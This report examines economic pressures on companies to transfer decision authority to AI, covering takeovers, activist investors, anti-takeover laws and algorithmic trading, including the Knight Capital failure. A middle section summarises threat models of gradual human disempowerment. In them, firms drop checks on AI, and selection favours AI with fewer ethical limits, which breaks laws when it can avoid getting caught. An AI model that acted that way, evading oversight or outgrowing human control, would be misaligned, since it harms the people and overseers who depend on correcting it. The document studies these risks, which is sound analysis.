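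AI gives the chief executive a private alternative to the board's advice. In a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), Ferreira gives the example of an acquisition. A chief executive who once relied on directors to think through the risks may now get scenarios and comparisons from AI, and involve the directors later. The board then gives less advice and sees less of how the chief executive reached the decision. The company has to make the board even friendlier to keep the chief executive talking to it.

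In Ferreira and Li's numerical example, the board's help succeeds 60% of the time. Without AI, shareholders do best with a board that has a 50% chance of being willing to dismiss a weak chief executive. If AI can solve 20% of the problems that defeat the chief executive, the best chance for shareholders falls to 28%. If AI also makes the chief executive's own skills 50% stronger, it falls to 23%. The bonus falls too, so the chief executive gains job security but loses pay and ends up no better off.

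The effect on the company depends on how the chief executive uses AI. AI that replaces the board's advice reduces the company's value, while AI that improves the chief executive's own skills raises it despite the weaker monitoring. Directors' use of AI reverses the effect only if it helps them much more than it helps the chief executive. Ferreira thinks this is unlikely because chief executives use AI every day and most independent directors work part-time.

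The figures are illustrations, not estimates. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people with AI are slower to ask for help. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), whom Ferreira and Li cite, found that people who could see an AI answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered many more questions but got them right less often.

Ferreira and Li assume that the board still gives better advice than AI and that only a person can do the chief executive's job. If AI gave better advice than the board, the chief executive would have no reason to consult the board. In an extension of the model, AI can also find deals without the chief executive. Once it is good enough at this, shareholders do best by paying no bonus and not monitoring. The company would still have a chief executive and a board, but neither would have much to do.

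If Ferreira and Li are right, a chief executive who uses AI well or refuses to let it take over the job has less to fear from the board. Pressure to hand control to AI would then have to come from outside the board.

### The market for corporate control

Aghion and Tirole treat takeovers and proxy fights as ways of taking back authority that shareholders have delegated. Taking it back is expensive, so it happens only when the loss from leaving the managers alone is greater than the cost of removing them.

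Henry Manne gave the classic account of takeovers in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965). If managers run a company badly, some shareholders sell and the share price falls below what the company could be worth under better managers. The lower the price, the more a buyer can earn by taking control and improving the business. Managers who fear a takeover will work harder even if no buyer appears. On this account, if a company refuses to use profitable AI, anyone who can buy the company can profit by installing the AI.

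The account requires share prices to reflect the quality of management fairly well. It also requires existing shareholders to leave the buyer enough of the gain to make a bid worthwhile. Grossman and Hart showed in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1980) why the second condition may fail.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and would be worth $140 under AI management. A buyer who plans to make that change offers $120. A shareholder with a hundred shares is too small to affect the result, and if the bid succeeds without them, each share they keep will be worth $140, so they do better by refusing. If every small shareholder reasons this way, the bid fails, even though they would all have gained $20 a share. To succeed, the buyer would have to offer the full $140, which leaves nothing to cover the cost of the bid. The takeover may therefore not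 happen, even if everyone agrees that the new management would make the company more valuable.

Grossman and Hart's remedy was to let a successful buyer take some value from the shareholders who held out, for example by having the company sell assets cheaply to another business the buyer owns. Shareholders who expect this are more willing to sell. In practice, buyers can also buy some shares quietly before they bid, or use their new majority to approve a merger that buys out the remaining shareholders. Large shareholders know that their decisions affect the outcome, so they have less reason to hold out. Takeovers do happen, but the sellers usually keep much of the gain.

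### How large the gain must be

A simple calculation shows how much AI would have to add before it paid to remove a board. Take a company worth $10 billion on the stock market, and assume that a buyer must pay a 30% premium and spend $0.3 billion on advisers, financing and the change of management. The buyer breaks even if:

Gain in value = $3 billion premium + $0.3 billion costs = $3.3 billion, or 33%

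AI management would have to add more than 33% to the company's value to pay for the takeover. If investors kept valuing the company at the same multiple of its profit, its profit would also have to rise by a third.

An activist investor needs much less, because it does not buy the whole company or pay a premium for control. Gantchev estimated in *The Costs of Shareholder Activism* (2013) that a campaign ending in a proxy fight costs $10.71 million on average. The estimate comes from how American hedge funds conducted their campaigns in the 2000s, not from their bills. An activist with 5% of the shares gets 5% of any gain, so it breaks even if:

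Gain in value = $10.7 million ÷ 5% = $214 million, or 2.1%

The campaign costs about 0.1% of the company's value, but the activist needs a gain twenty times that size to break even, because the other shareholders receive 95% of the gain and pay none of the cost. This is another example of Grossman and Hart's free-rider problem.

Both thresholds assume the plan is certain to work. If the buyer thinks AI management has an even chance of success and will add nothing if it fails, the gain from success must exceed 66%. An activist with an even chance of winning needs a gain of 4.3%. Campaign costs have probably risen since the period Gantchev's data covers, and a cost of $16 million would raise the activist's basic threshold from 2.1% to 3.2%. The activist also takes on the risk of holding $500 million in one company, and buying that many shares may push up the price.

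The calculations also omit factors that could make intervention easier. The buyer may have other ways to add value, such as merging two sets of warehouses, so AI may not have to supply the whole 33%. A buyer that already owned 5% of the shares would pay the premium only on the rest, which would reduce the threshold to 31.5%. The activist can profit even if the business doesn't improve, as long as other investors become enthusiastic about its AI plan and it sells in time. Neither calculation accounts for the possibility that the board adopts the plan itself as soon as the pressure begins.

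The percentages also vary with the size of the company. A campaign against a smaller company costs less relative to the activist's stake only if the activist spends less on it. For the retailer, worth $4.5 billion, a fund with 6% of the shares would need a gain of about 4% to cover the cost of a campaign. AI pricing could add $750 million to the retailer's value, a gain of about 17%. That is about four times what the fund needs but only about half of what a buyer needs.

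Little of that gain comes from removing people. If having the manager sign the price list costs $1 million a year, ending that requirement would add $15 million, or 0.3%, to the retailer's value. The fund's share would be $900,000, so it would not spend $10.7 million to get the change. Investors therefore have much more reason to fight over whether a company uses AI than over whether a person has final approval, unless that person slows the system down or makes its decisions noticeably worse.

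### Competition as natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a different argument that doesn't depend on takeovers or activists. He compares companies and their AI systems to species. Natural selection occurs wherever designs vary, survivors pass on their features, and some features help designs survive. Hendrycks expects companies to use different AI systems with different goals, copy the systems that do well, and abandon the rest.

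Hendrycks describes a scenario, which he calls speculative, in which people gradually lose control to AI. At first they check the AI's work carefully. After months without having to correct it, they drop the checks to save money. They then give the AI vaguer tasks, such as planning a whole marketing campaign, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist these changes lose business to competitors that accept them.

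Selection may also favour AI systems with fewer ethical constraints. Hendrycks compares a system that must never break the law with one that only has to avoid getting caught. The second has more options and will sometimes make more money. A company might therefore feel pressure to relax the limits on its AI as well as to use it more.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to the whole economy. AI systems can run without rest, and a company can copy a trained system far more cheaply than it can train another person. The systems' work may become too fast and complex for people to supervise, so a company that insists on supervision would give up much of the advantage. Investors fund businesses that can grow this way.

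Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the economy serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does the work, people lose the wages that let them influence what companies produce. They might still live well while their share of economic power shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worst case, which they call absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

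Fiduciary duty plays almost no part in either argument. Hendrycks names competition between companies or countries as the driving force, and Kulveit and colleagues put competitive pressure first among the reasons to adopt AI. This pressure would be much the same if directors had no duties to shareholders, so a legislature could not remove it by changing those duties.

The speed of selection depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose companies that let AI decide have 10% of a market, and each year their sales grow 2% relative to their rivals' sales. They would need about 111 years to reach half the market. With a 10% relative advantage, they would need about 23 years. Companies can also copy a successful rival, which would be much faster than waiting for competition to drive them out of business. But a board can copy a rival's AI and still keep a human reviewer, unless the reviewer is what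 made the company uncompetitive.

### What could slow the process

A company with market power, because it has loyal customers or few rivals, can choose to pay for human managers out of its profits, much as craigslist could afford to charge for only a few of its listings. The profit it gives up may attract a buyer, unless a founder holds most of the votes.

Hendrycks considers an extreme case in which one trustworthy AI laboratory dominates the market and shapes nearly all advanced AI as it wishes. The laboratory would not have to cut corners to beat rivals, but Hendrycks thinks the scenario highly improbable. For ordinary companies, Kulveit and colleagues' point about investors suggests that protection has limits. A protected company can survive with human managers, but it may shrink relative to the rest of the economy if investors put new money elsewhere.

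Adoption has also been slow so far. Ferreira and Li wrote in August 2026 that companies still rarely let AI analyse complex business decisions independently. They cite a 2025 survey by Ransbotham and colleagues, in which even among the most advanced adopters, only 54% were pursuing uses where AI both decides and acts. But two to three times as many of the same respondents expected AI to have decision-making authority in three years as said it already did.

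Slow adoption is consistent with the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which is about gradual change. They add that companies may stop investing in human skills before AI is ready to replace them. If the retailer expects to automate pricing in five years, it has little reason to train new price-setters now. By then its remaining staff may be poor at checking the AI, and human review will look like a waste of money partly because the company let those skills decline.

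Liability gives companies a reason to keep people involved. If human review costs the retailer $1 million a year, it pays for itself when it lowers the annual chance of a $50 million legal claim by more than two percentage points. Fagan expects ordinary contract and accident law to keep controlling the harm that autonomous systems cause, as long as someone can trace the systems to an owner.

But liability protects human control only while people catch mistakes that machines miss. Fagan's tax company could dismiss its human checkers without neglecting its duties once the software outperformed them. Hendrycks points out that a company may also accept fines if breaking the law earns more than the fines cost. Liability best deters this when regulators detect most violations and the penalties exceed the profits.

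Companies that use the same AI may also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose ten retailers each face a 5% yearly chance of a $50 million pricing error. If their errors are independent, all ten will almost never fail together, but if they share one system with one flaw, there is a 5% chance each year that all ten fail at once. A retailer that kept human price-setters would gain customers when the others failed, so the risk of shared errors gives some companies a reason not to use the same AI as their competitors.

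Competition is a weak defence against such errors, however, because a company loses little business to rivals that make the same mistake. Each retailer's expected loss is $2.5 million a year whether the errors are shared or not. The extra harm from a simultaneous failure falls largely on customers and suppliers, who have no unaffected retailer to turn to. Hendrycks expects companies to use many different systems with different goals, which would make shared failures less likely. Park's experiments give some reason to doubt this, because companies that use the same supplier's model can change its instructions but still share its training.

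Regulation could protect human control more directly. If every retailer had to employ someone able to understand and reverse its AI's prices, none would lose business to domestic rivals by doing so. A rule that required only a human signature would be cheaper to obey, but it would protect only people's formal authority and leave real authority with the AI.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments will act in time. They point out that employers must pay human workers a minimum wage, pay payroll taxes and keep workplaces safe, but face few comparable burdens when they use AI, so existing rules favour replacing people. They also expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Competing countries may hesitate to hold back their own firms. Hendrycks nevertheless includes regulation among the possible remedies. Kulveit and colleagues propose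 ways to slow the process, though they say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

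## Statistical studies of activist investors and takeovers

Economists have measured what happened at thousands of American companies after activist investors bought stakes in them, or after a new law made takeovers harder. Most of their data is from before 2012, so it includes no boards that handed decisions to modern AI systems. But it shows whether boards under pressure from investors change how they run their companies, and whether those changes are profitable.

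### What activists ask for and how share prices respond

American law makes activism fairly easy to trace. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company and wants to influence it must file a Schedule 13D, a public form that states the size and purpose of the stake. *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (Brav, Jiang and colleagues, 2008) used these filings and news reports to study 1,059 campaigns by 236 hedge funds between 2001 and 2006.

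They measured each target's abnormal return, which is how much its shares gained beyond what the market's movement would predict. The average was about 7% from 20 days before the announcement to 20 days after it, and the shares did not lose this gain over the following year. At the $4.5 billion retailer, a 7% rise would be $315 million. A fund with 6% of the shares would gain about $19 million, more than the $10.7 million that an average proxy contest costs.

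Shares rose most when the activist sought a sale of the company or a change in business strategy, such as selling off side businesses. Demands about debt, dividends or governance, including demands to remove the chief executive, had no statistically significant effect. Pressing a retailer to adopt AI pricing is a demand for a change in strategy, but pressing it to replace its chief executive with AI is closer to a governance demand, which investors have not usually rewarded.

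In almost half the campaigns, the fund said only that the shares were too cheap or that it could help raise their value, and did no more than talk to management. Funds called for more efficient operations in about 12% of campaigns, and for the removal of the chief executive or chairman in fewer than 6%. The typical fund never held more than about 9% of the shares, so it needed the cooperation of managers or the support of other shareholders. Even so, funds with specific goals achieved them at least partly in about two-thirds of cases.

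One such campaign began in November 2005, when the hedge fund Pirate Capital disclosed a 7.9% stake in the mining company James River Coal. Three months later the fund blamed the company's missteps on the chief executive's lack of operating experience in the coal industry, and demanded that the board consider a sale. The company hired an investment bank to look for bidders, and that August it gave Pirate's representatives three board seats.

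Chief executives have reason to fear such campaigns. Brav and colleagues found that in the year after a campaign, the turnover rate of chief executives rose by almost ten percentage points, adjusted for turnover at similar companies, and their average pay fell by about $1 million. In *The Recent Evolution of Shareholder Activism in the United States*, Tonello counted 127 campaigns between 2018 and October 2025 that openly sought to replace the chief executive, 48 of which led to a change.

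Activists find it harder to win elections. They started 57 proxy contests at companies in the Russell 3000 index in the first ten months of 2025, but only eight came to a vote. The companies won five of those, and activists won some of the seats they wanted in the other three. The other 49 contests ended when the activist withdrew or the company made concessions. A board may therefore give in to a demand for AI without a vote on it.

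### Whether the gains last

A rise in the share price shows what investors expect, and they may be wrong. Martin Lipton, a lawyer whose firm advises companies, argued that activists raise short-term profits by cutting investment that a company needs later. *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang, 2015) tested this by following the targets of about 2,000 interventions, made between 1994 and 2007, for up to five years.

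One of their measures was return on assets, a company's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation as a share of its assets. The other was Tobin's Q, which compares what investors think a company is worth with the value in its accounts:

Q = (market value of shares + book value of debt) ÷ (book value of shares + book value of debt)

The average target's Q was 0.47 below its industry's average in the year of the intervention and 0.14 below five years later. Over the same period, the gap in return on assets shrank from 2.5 percentage points to 0.4. Bebchuk and colleagues found no sign of the later decline that Lipton had predicted, even after hostile campaigns or campaigns that reduced investment.

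These results are better evidence that activism did no lasting harm than that it did good. The targets' average Q rose only from 2.08 to 2.15, so the gap with their industries narrowed mostly because the industry averages fell. The later figures also leave out many of the original companies. Within five years, 49% of the targets had disappeared from the data, mostly because another company had bought them, compared with 42% of similar companies that activists had not targeted.

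Struggling companies may also recover without an activist's help. In *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Hedge Fund Activist Interventions* (2018), deHaan, Larcker and McClure examined 1,964 interventions between 1994 and 2011. When they compared each target with a company of similar size, industry and return on assets, the targets seemed to improve more. But many targets' return on assets had been following an unusual trend before the activist arrived. When they also matched companies on this trend, the extra improvement disappeared.

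They also questioned the gains in share prices, because a simple average counts a tiny company as much as a huge one. If a company worth $20 million gains 50% and another worth $10 billion loses 1%, the average return is 24.5%, but shareholders as a group lose $90 million.

The average company targeted by activists gained 5.9% over two years, but the smallest fifth of companies, worth only $22 million on average, accounted for the gain. The other four-fifths lost 1.6%, a result statistically indistinguishable from zero. When deHaan and colleagues weighted companies by size, the initial rise was less than half the simple average of 5.4%, and the long-term gain was also indistinguishable from zero. They found no evidence that activists had destroyed value either.

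This makes a campaign at a company as large as the retailer look much less attractive. If the retailer's shares rose by less than 2.7%, a fund with 6% of them would gain less than $7.3 million, which would not pay for an average proxy contest. A campaign could still be worthwhile if it cost less and ended in a settlement, or if the fund had good reason to think that AI would raise profits by more than activists' usual proposals do.

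Shareholders did best when another company bought the target. The 19% of targets that were bought had a two-year return, weighted by size, of 26.4%, while those that stayed public for at least two years had no significant gain. Buyers may have chosen the companies with the best prospects, and part of the return is the premium they paid for control. Still, an activist who thinks a retailer is wasting the opportunity to use AI might do better to press for its sale than to argue with its board about adopting the technology.

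### Factories, workers and computers

Brav, Jiang and Kim (2011), in *The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, used US Census Bureau records, which follow a factory even after its owner sells it or leaves the stock market. This avoided the problem of companies disappearing from the data. They matched 368 campaigns between 1994 and 2007 to at least one factory each. They then estimated each factory's total factor productivity, meaning how much it produced beyond what its labour, equipment and materials would predict for its industry that year.

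Productivity at the targets' factories fell before the activist arrived and recovered within three years. The recovery was 5.2% to 11.8% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely factories in an industry differ. If productivity follows a bell curve, a gain that size would move a factory from the middle of its industry past two to five of every hundred competitors. The gain was larger, at 27% to 31% of a standard deviation, when the activist had called for a new business strategy or a sale.

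Brav and colleagues estimate that getting rid of weak factories accounted for about a quarter of the target companies' overall gain in productivity. Targets sold about 23% of their factories within three years, compared with 13% at other companies. The factories they sold had been doing badly and improved under their new owners.

They tried to rule out other explanations in several ways. Factories that had declined similarly but had no activist involved did not recover. Gains after hostile campaigns, in which managers were clearly not planning the changes anyway, were at least as large as gains after friendly ones.

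The most informative test used funds that already owned more than 5% of a company as passive investors and then declared that they wanted to influence it. Productivity at these companies rose more than at companies where funds stayed passive, by 8.5% to 12.6% of a standard deviation. Since the funds' holdings barely changed, skill at choosing cheap shares could not easily explain the difference. But the difference was no longer significant after allowing for differences between industries, and a fund may become active just when it sees that change is possible. Brav and colleagues do not claim that activists would improve a company chosen at random.

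The factory results and the sceptical results of deHaan and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because the sceptical tests of operating performance leave out companies that disappeared within two years. The factory records show the largest gains at such companies, with factories whose owners soon left the stock market improving about three times as much as the others. Activism may therefore improve a business mainly by bringing in new owners, and have less effect on boards that stay independent. The factory study covers only manufacturing, so its results may not apply to retailers or banks.

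Workers got little of the benefit. Output per hour rose by 8% to 9% over three years, while hourly pay rose by about 1%, an increase that could be due to chance. *The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (2015) describes hours as stagnant, and the working paper version reports a fall that was not statistically significant.

The factory study also offers some direct evidence about technology. When activists arrived, the targets' factories were spending less on computers than similar factories. Within two years they had caught up, increasing this spending by 8% to 9% of the value of their capital stock. Where computer spending grew most, productivity rose by 13.4% of a standard deviation, compared with 4.5% elsewhere. The computers may not have caused the larger gain, because factories that were already recovering could also afford more of them. The data on computers covers only 2001 to 2009,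 and the larger gain is statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

Other kinds of ownership change may also speed up the use of technology. Agrawal and Tambe, whom Brav and colleagues cite, studied private equity firms, which buy whole companies to improve and resell them. They argue that the firms' investment in information technology teaches employees skills that later bring higher wages and longer employment. Ma, Ouimet and Simintzi, in *Mergers and Acquisitions, Technological Change, and Inequality*, linked mergers to a smaller share of routine jobs and a larger share of highly skilled ones, which they attribute partly to automation. New owners who bring in technology may therefore make some employees more valuable while replacing others.

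### What managers do when takeovers become harder

Studies of activism can follow only the companies that activists picked, but a change in the law can show how managers behave when they have less reason to fear a takeover, even at companies nobody planned to bid for. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) studies the business combination laws that 30 American states passed between 1985 and 1991. Under these laws, a buyer who acquires a large stake without the board's approval cannot merge with the company or sell its assets for three to five years. Hostile buyers in the 1980s often planned to repay their loans by selling the target's assets, so the laws made their bids harder to finance.

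A state's anti-takeover law protected companies incorporated there, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and the other by a California company. Both faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company gained protection when Delaware passed its law in 1988. Their data included 224,188 yearly observations of factories from 1976 to 1995.

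After a law passed, factory workers' wages at the protected companies rose by about 1%. The chance that a company would close or sell a factory in a given year, normally about 9%, fell by more than two percentage points. The chance that it would open or buy one, normally about 6%, fell by almost two. The protected factories fell by about one percentile in their industry's productivity ranking. Return on capital fell by 0.8 percentage points, but this result nearly disappeared when the comparison allowed for different trends at large and small factories.

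Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the average manager with less to fear from takeovers avoids difficult decisions and enjoys a "quiet life" rather than building an empire. Giving AI control of a retailer's prices would be such a decision if it meant dismissing colleagues, so managers who are safe from takeover might put it off even when it would be profitable.

The results for office workers are the most relevant to AI, which can replace office work more easily than factory work. White-collar wages rose by about 4% at protected companies, and staffing in their head offices and other support offices rose by roughly 8% to 11%. The staffing evidence is weaker because the records cover only four separate years. They also omit the offices' locations, so Bertrand and Mullainathan could not check whether local conditions explained the increase.

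Competition may do more than the fear of takeover to keep managers efficient. Giroud and Mueller (2010), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that after states passed laws that made takeovers harder, operating performance fell in industries with little competition, but not significantly in competitive ones. Companies with strong rivals already lose business if their managers let costs rise, so investors' power to remove managers would matter most at companies that face little competition.

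### The dispute over anti-takeover laws

Researchers have used anti-takeover laws to study debt, innovation, executive pay and much else. *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes* (2014) argues that these studies have serious flaws and that economists must therefore reassess most of what they believe about the effects of a takeover threat.

One difficulty is that the laws may have given managers little extra protection. Delaware's courts approved the poison pill in 1985, three years before the state passed its business combination law. A board that could already block a bid with a pill had less need of the new law.

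Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that share prices fell by about 0.5% on average when states adopted anti-takeover laws, which suggests that investors expected the laws to have some effect. The evidence on whether the laws reduced takeovers is mixed. Of the two studies they cite, one found that takeover attempts grew much less in states that passed the laws, while the other found little sign that the laws made takeovers rarer.

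A second difficulty is that some companies helped to bring about the laws that protected them. People called Arizona's statute the "Greyhound Bill" because executives of the bus company Greyhound had practically written it. If a company lobbies for protection because it is already in trouble, a later fall in its productivity may have nothing to do with the law. Bertrand and Mullainathan reply that usually only one company pushed for each law, so the law was an outside event for most other companies in the state. They also found no significant change in wages or productivity in the year before a law passed, and they got similar results when they left out Delaware companies.

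Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, argue that an anti-takeover law's effect on a company depended on the state's other anti-takeover laws, the company's existing defences and important court rulings. When they controlled for these factors and for which companies had lobbied for the laws, the conclusions of nine earlier studies changed substantially.

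The checks that Bertrand and Mullainathan ran are good evidence that the changes did not begin before the laws. They do less to answer the objection that many boards already had strong defences, and that a law adding no protection could not have caused the changes. If the critics are right, managers may still fear takeovers, but economists would know less about how much that fear affects them. The "quiet life" would remain a plausible account of managers, with weaker evidence behind it.

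### From new tools to a transfer of authority

None of these studies observed a company transferring executive authority to a machine. They measured share prices, productivity, wages and spending, but not who made each decision or whether anyone could overrule it. A retailer that bought a pricing system would show the same computer spending whether the system gave forecasts to a manager or set every price without review.

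The studies record authority passing from some people to others. Activists gained board seats, companies sold factories to new owners, and other people replaced chief executives who lost their jobs. Disney, for example, replaced Bob Chapek with its former chief executive Bob Iger after an activist had criticised Chapek's leadership. Brav and colleagues attribute part of the gain in productivity to closer monitoring of managers and employees. An investor who believes in monitoring might want a company to use AI to watch its managers more closely, but might also want a person to oversee the AI.

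The evidence suggests that a retailer far behind its competitors in using AI will hear from activists or bidders, and that its board will often make some concession. There is much less reason to expect investors to insist on removing the manager who approves the prices, because that would add far less to the company's value than selling businesses or adopting new strategies, as activists have sought.

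Researchers could test directly for a transfer of authority by recording how many decisions took effect without human approval, and how often people reversed the AI's choices, before and after an activist arrived. They could then compare the targets with similar companies that had no activist. The most useful cases would again be those in which a passive fund became active without buying many more shares. If human approval declined faster at those companies than at companies where funds stayed passive, and industry differences did not fully explain the gap, that would be evidence that investors were pushing companies to give up control as well as to buy software.

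## How securities trading was handed to algorithms

Securities trading is the best-documented case of companies letting machines make decisions that could ruin the company. Exchanges record every order, so economists can see when computers took over from people and what happened to prices. In about fifteen years, brokers and trading firms went from handling orders one at a time to setting limits on software that can place a thousand orders a second. Clients and rivals gave them strong reasons to automate, regardless of what their shareholders or the courts thought.

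### From floor brokers to algorithms

A pension fund that wanted to buy 30,000 IBM shares in the 1990s might have hired a broker on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). The broker would buy a few shares at a time through the day, because one large order would have driven up the price. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, describe how execution algorithms took over this work. These programs split the order into small pieces and set the time, venue and price for each. They cost less than a floor broker, and by 2008 virtually every large brokerage offered clients a range of them.

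The fund manager still decided to buy IBM, and the program controlled only how the shares were bought. Hedge funds and brokerages automated more by using algorithms to make markets. Market makers offer to buy and sell the same share all day and earn the spread, the gap between the two prices. The new firms competed with the NYSE's own market makers, called specialists. The fastest trading of this kind became known as high-frequency trading. The term has no precise legal definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014), but usually describes algorithms that place orders within tiny fractions of a second.

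American regulators encouraged the change. In 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let electronic exchanges compete with the traditional ones. In 2005 it adopted a rule against trading at a worse price than another exchange was displaying, but the rule protected only prices that a computer could accept immediately. An exchange that handled orders by hand could therefore lose business even when it had the best price.

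Estimates of how much trading is automated depend on what is counted. Hendershott and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms accounted for about a third of American trading volume in 2007, up from almost nothing a decade earlier. In 2011, the CFA Institute put the share for high-frequency trading alone at about 70% in the United States and nearly 40% in Europe. A later WatersTechnology article, *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*, put the American share at just over half.

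The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, studied 100 stocks from nine countries in May 2013. It found that high-frequency trading made up 24% to 43% of the value traded, as the law firm CMS reported in *ESMA* (2014). The lower figure covers only specialist firms, while the higher one includes investment banks that traded some stocks in the same way. High-frequency trading's share of orders was 58% to 76%, according to WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders*. This share is higher because algorithms cancel most of their orders. Hendershott and colleagues quote a Nasdaq executive who said that customers had gone from one order per trade to as many as fifty.

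Securities trading is now usually automated. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) calls professional trading without algorithms "an exception", but gives no figure.

### What automation did to prices

Until 2003, NYSE specialists and their clerks typed in the exchange's best prices by hand, and could barely keep up. The exchange then let software publish a new price whenever the orders changed. It started with six large stocks on 29 January 2003, added more than 200 over the next two months, and switched the rest on 27 May. Hendershott and colleagues (2011) used this staggered timing to separate the effect of automation from other changes in the market, by comparing stocks that had switched with stocks that had not on the same day.

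Algorithms now had fresher prices to react to, and electronic messages about the most active stocks rose by about 50%. In the working-paper version, which covers 1,082 stocks, the spread on the largest stocks averaged about 2.4 cents a share and narrowed by roughly a tenth, making those stocks cheaper to trade. Hendershott and colleagues found no reliable effect on smaller stocks, most of which switched on the last day, leaving little to compare.

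Market makers kept some of the benefit. Their revenue per trade rose because algorithms could withdraw an outdated price before a better-informed trader took advantage of it. Hendershott and colleagues had expected competition to reduce this revenue. They suggest that good algorithms took time to build, so the first firms to have them faced little competition. Meanwhile, the specialists' share of trading in the largest stocks fell.

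The NYSE had automated its prices partly to free its staff to run a new service for large trades, a business it had been losing to algorithms and to private dealing between brokers. Hardly anyone used the service, and the exchange abandoned it in 2005 but kept the automatic prices. Specialists could still type in their own prices whenever they wanted.

### The race for speed

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studies a fund traded in New York and a futures contract traded in Chicago, both of which track the S&P 500 index of American shares. When the price of one moves, the other should follow, and a trader who buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one before that happens makes a profit at almost no risk. In 2005 the opportunity typically lasted about 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). By 2011 it lasted about 7 milliseconds. Competition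 had raised the speed a firm needed to earn the profit, but the profit from each opportunity had hardly changed.

A person takes roughly 200 milliseconds to react to even a simple signal. Someone who had to approve each of these trades would have been too slow in 2005 and nearly thirty times too slow in 2011.

There were also too many orders for people to check. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) reported that algorithms could place more than 1,000 orders a second. If each order took five seconds to check, a firm would need 5,000 checkers working at once, and prices would have moved before any of them finished.

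Budish and colleagues blame the race on exchanges processing orders one by one as they arrive, which always rewards being slightly faster than everyone else. They propose holding an auction every tenth of a second instead, with all the orders from that interval trading at a single price. The TRADE's *ESMA launches call for evidence* describes frequent auctions of this kind as a core part of European markets by 2026. These auctions can reduce the reward for speed, but they do not make human approval practical again, because nobody can consider an order in a tenth of a second.

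### The flash crash and the market access rule

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered shortly afterwards. Some trades went through at absurd prices, and James Angel, a finance professor, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that one in the auction house Sotheby's appeared at $100,000 a share. Angel argued that bad price data had made the crash worse, because market makers cannot trade without knowing the price. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithms make trading easier in normal conditions, but that some kinds may worsen periods of stress.

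Exchanges responded with circuit breakers for individual shares, which pause trading when a price moves too far. In November 2010 the SEC also adopted the market access rule, which it had proposed in January, before the crash. A main aim was to stop brokers from letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. The SEC calculated that a faulty algorithm placing 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, could send $720 million of orders if no one noticed for two minutes.

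The rule requires brokers to block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset financial limit or looks like a mistake. Brokers must control these limits themselves and review them at least once a year. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

The SEC's staff explained in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker may do the risk checks by hand only if the whole trade is manual. Their example is a floor broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person. If making the trade involves an electronic system, the checks must be automatic. The law therefore made brokers automate their supervision of electronic trading but let them keep trading by hand.

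### Knight Capital

The market access rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, nearly destroyed itself in 45 minutes. In July 2012 the SEC approved a new NYSE programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. To let its customers take part, Knight changed the software that split their orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges.

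According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In 2012 its programmers reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on, so that it would start the new code instead. They meant to delete the old code at the same time.

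A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 companies. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. The company lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute while the problem lasted.

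Knight's staff had chances to prevent or reduce the loss. In the hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent employees 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior employees saw shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

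Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake. It corrected the system involved without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

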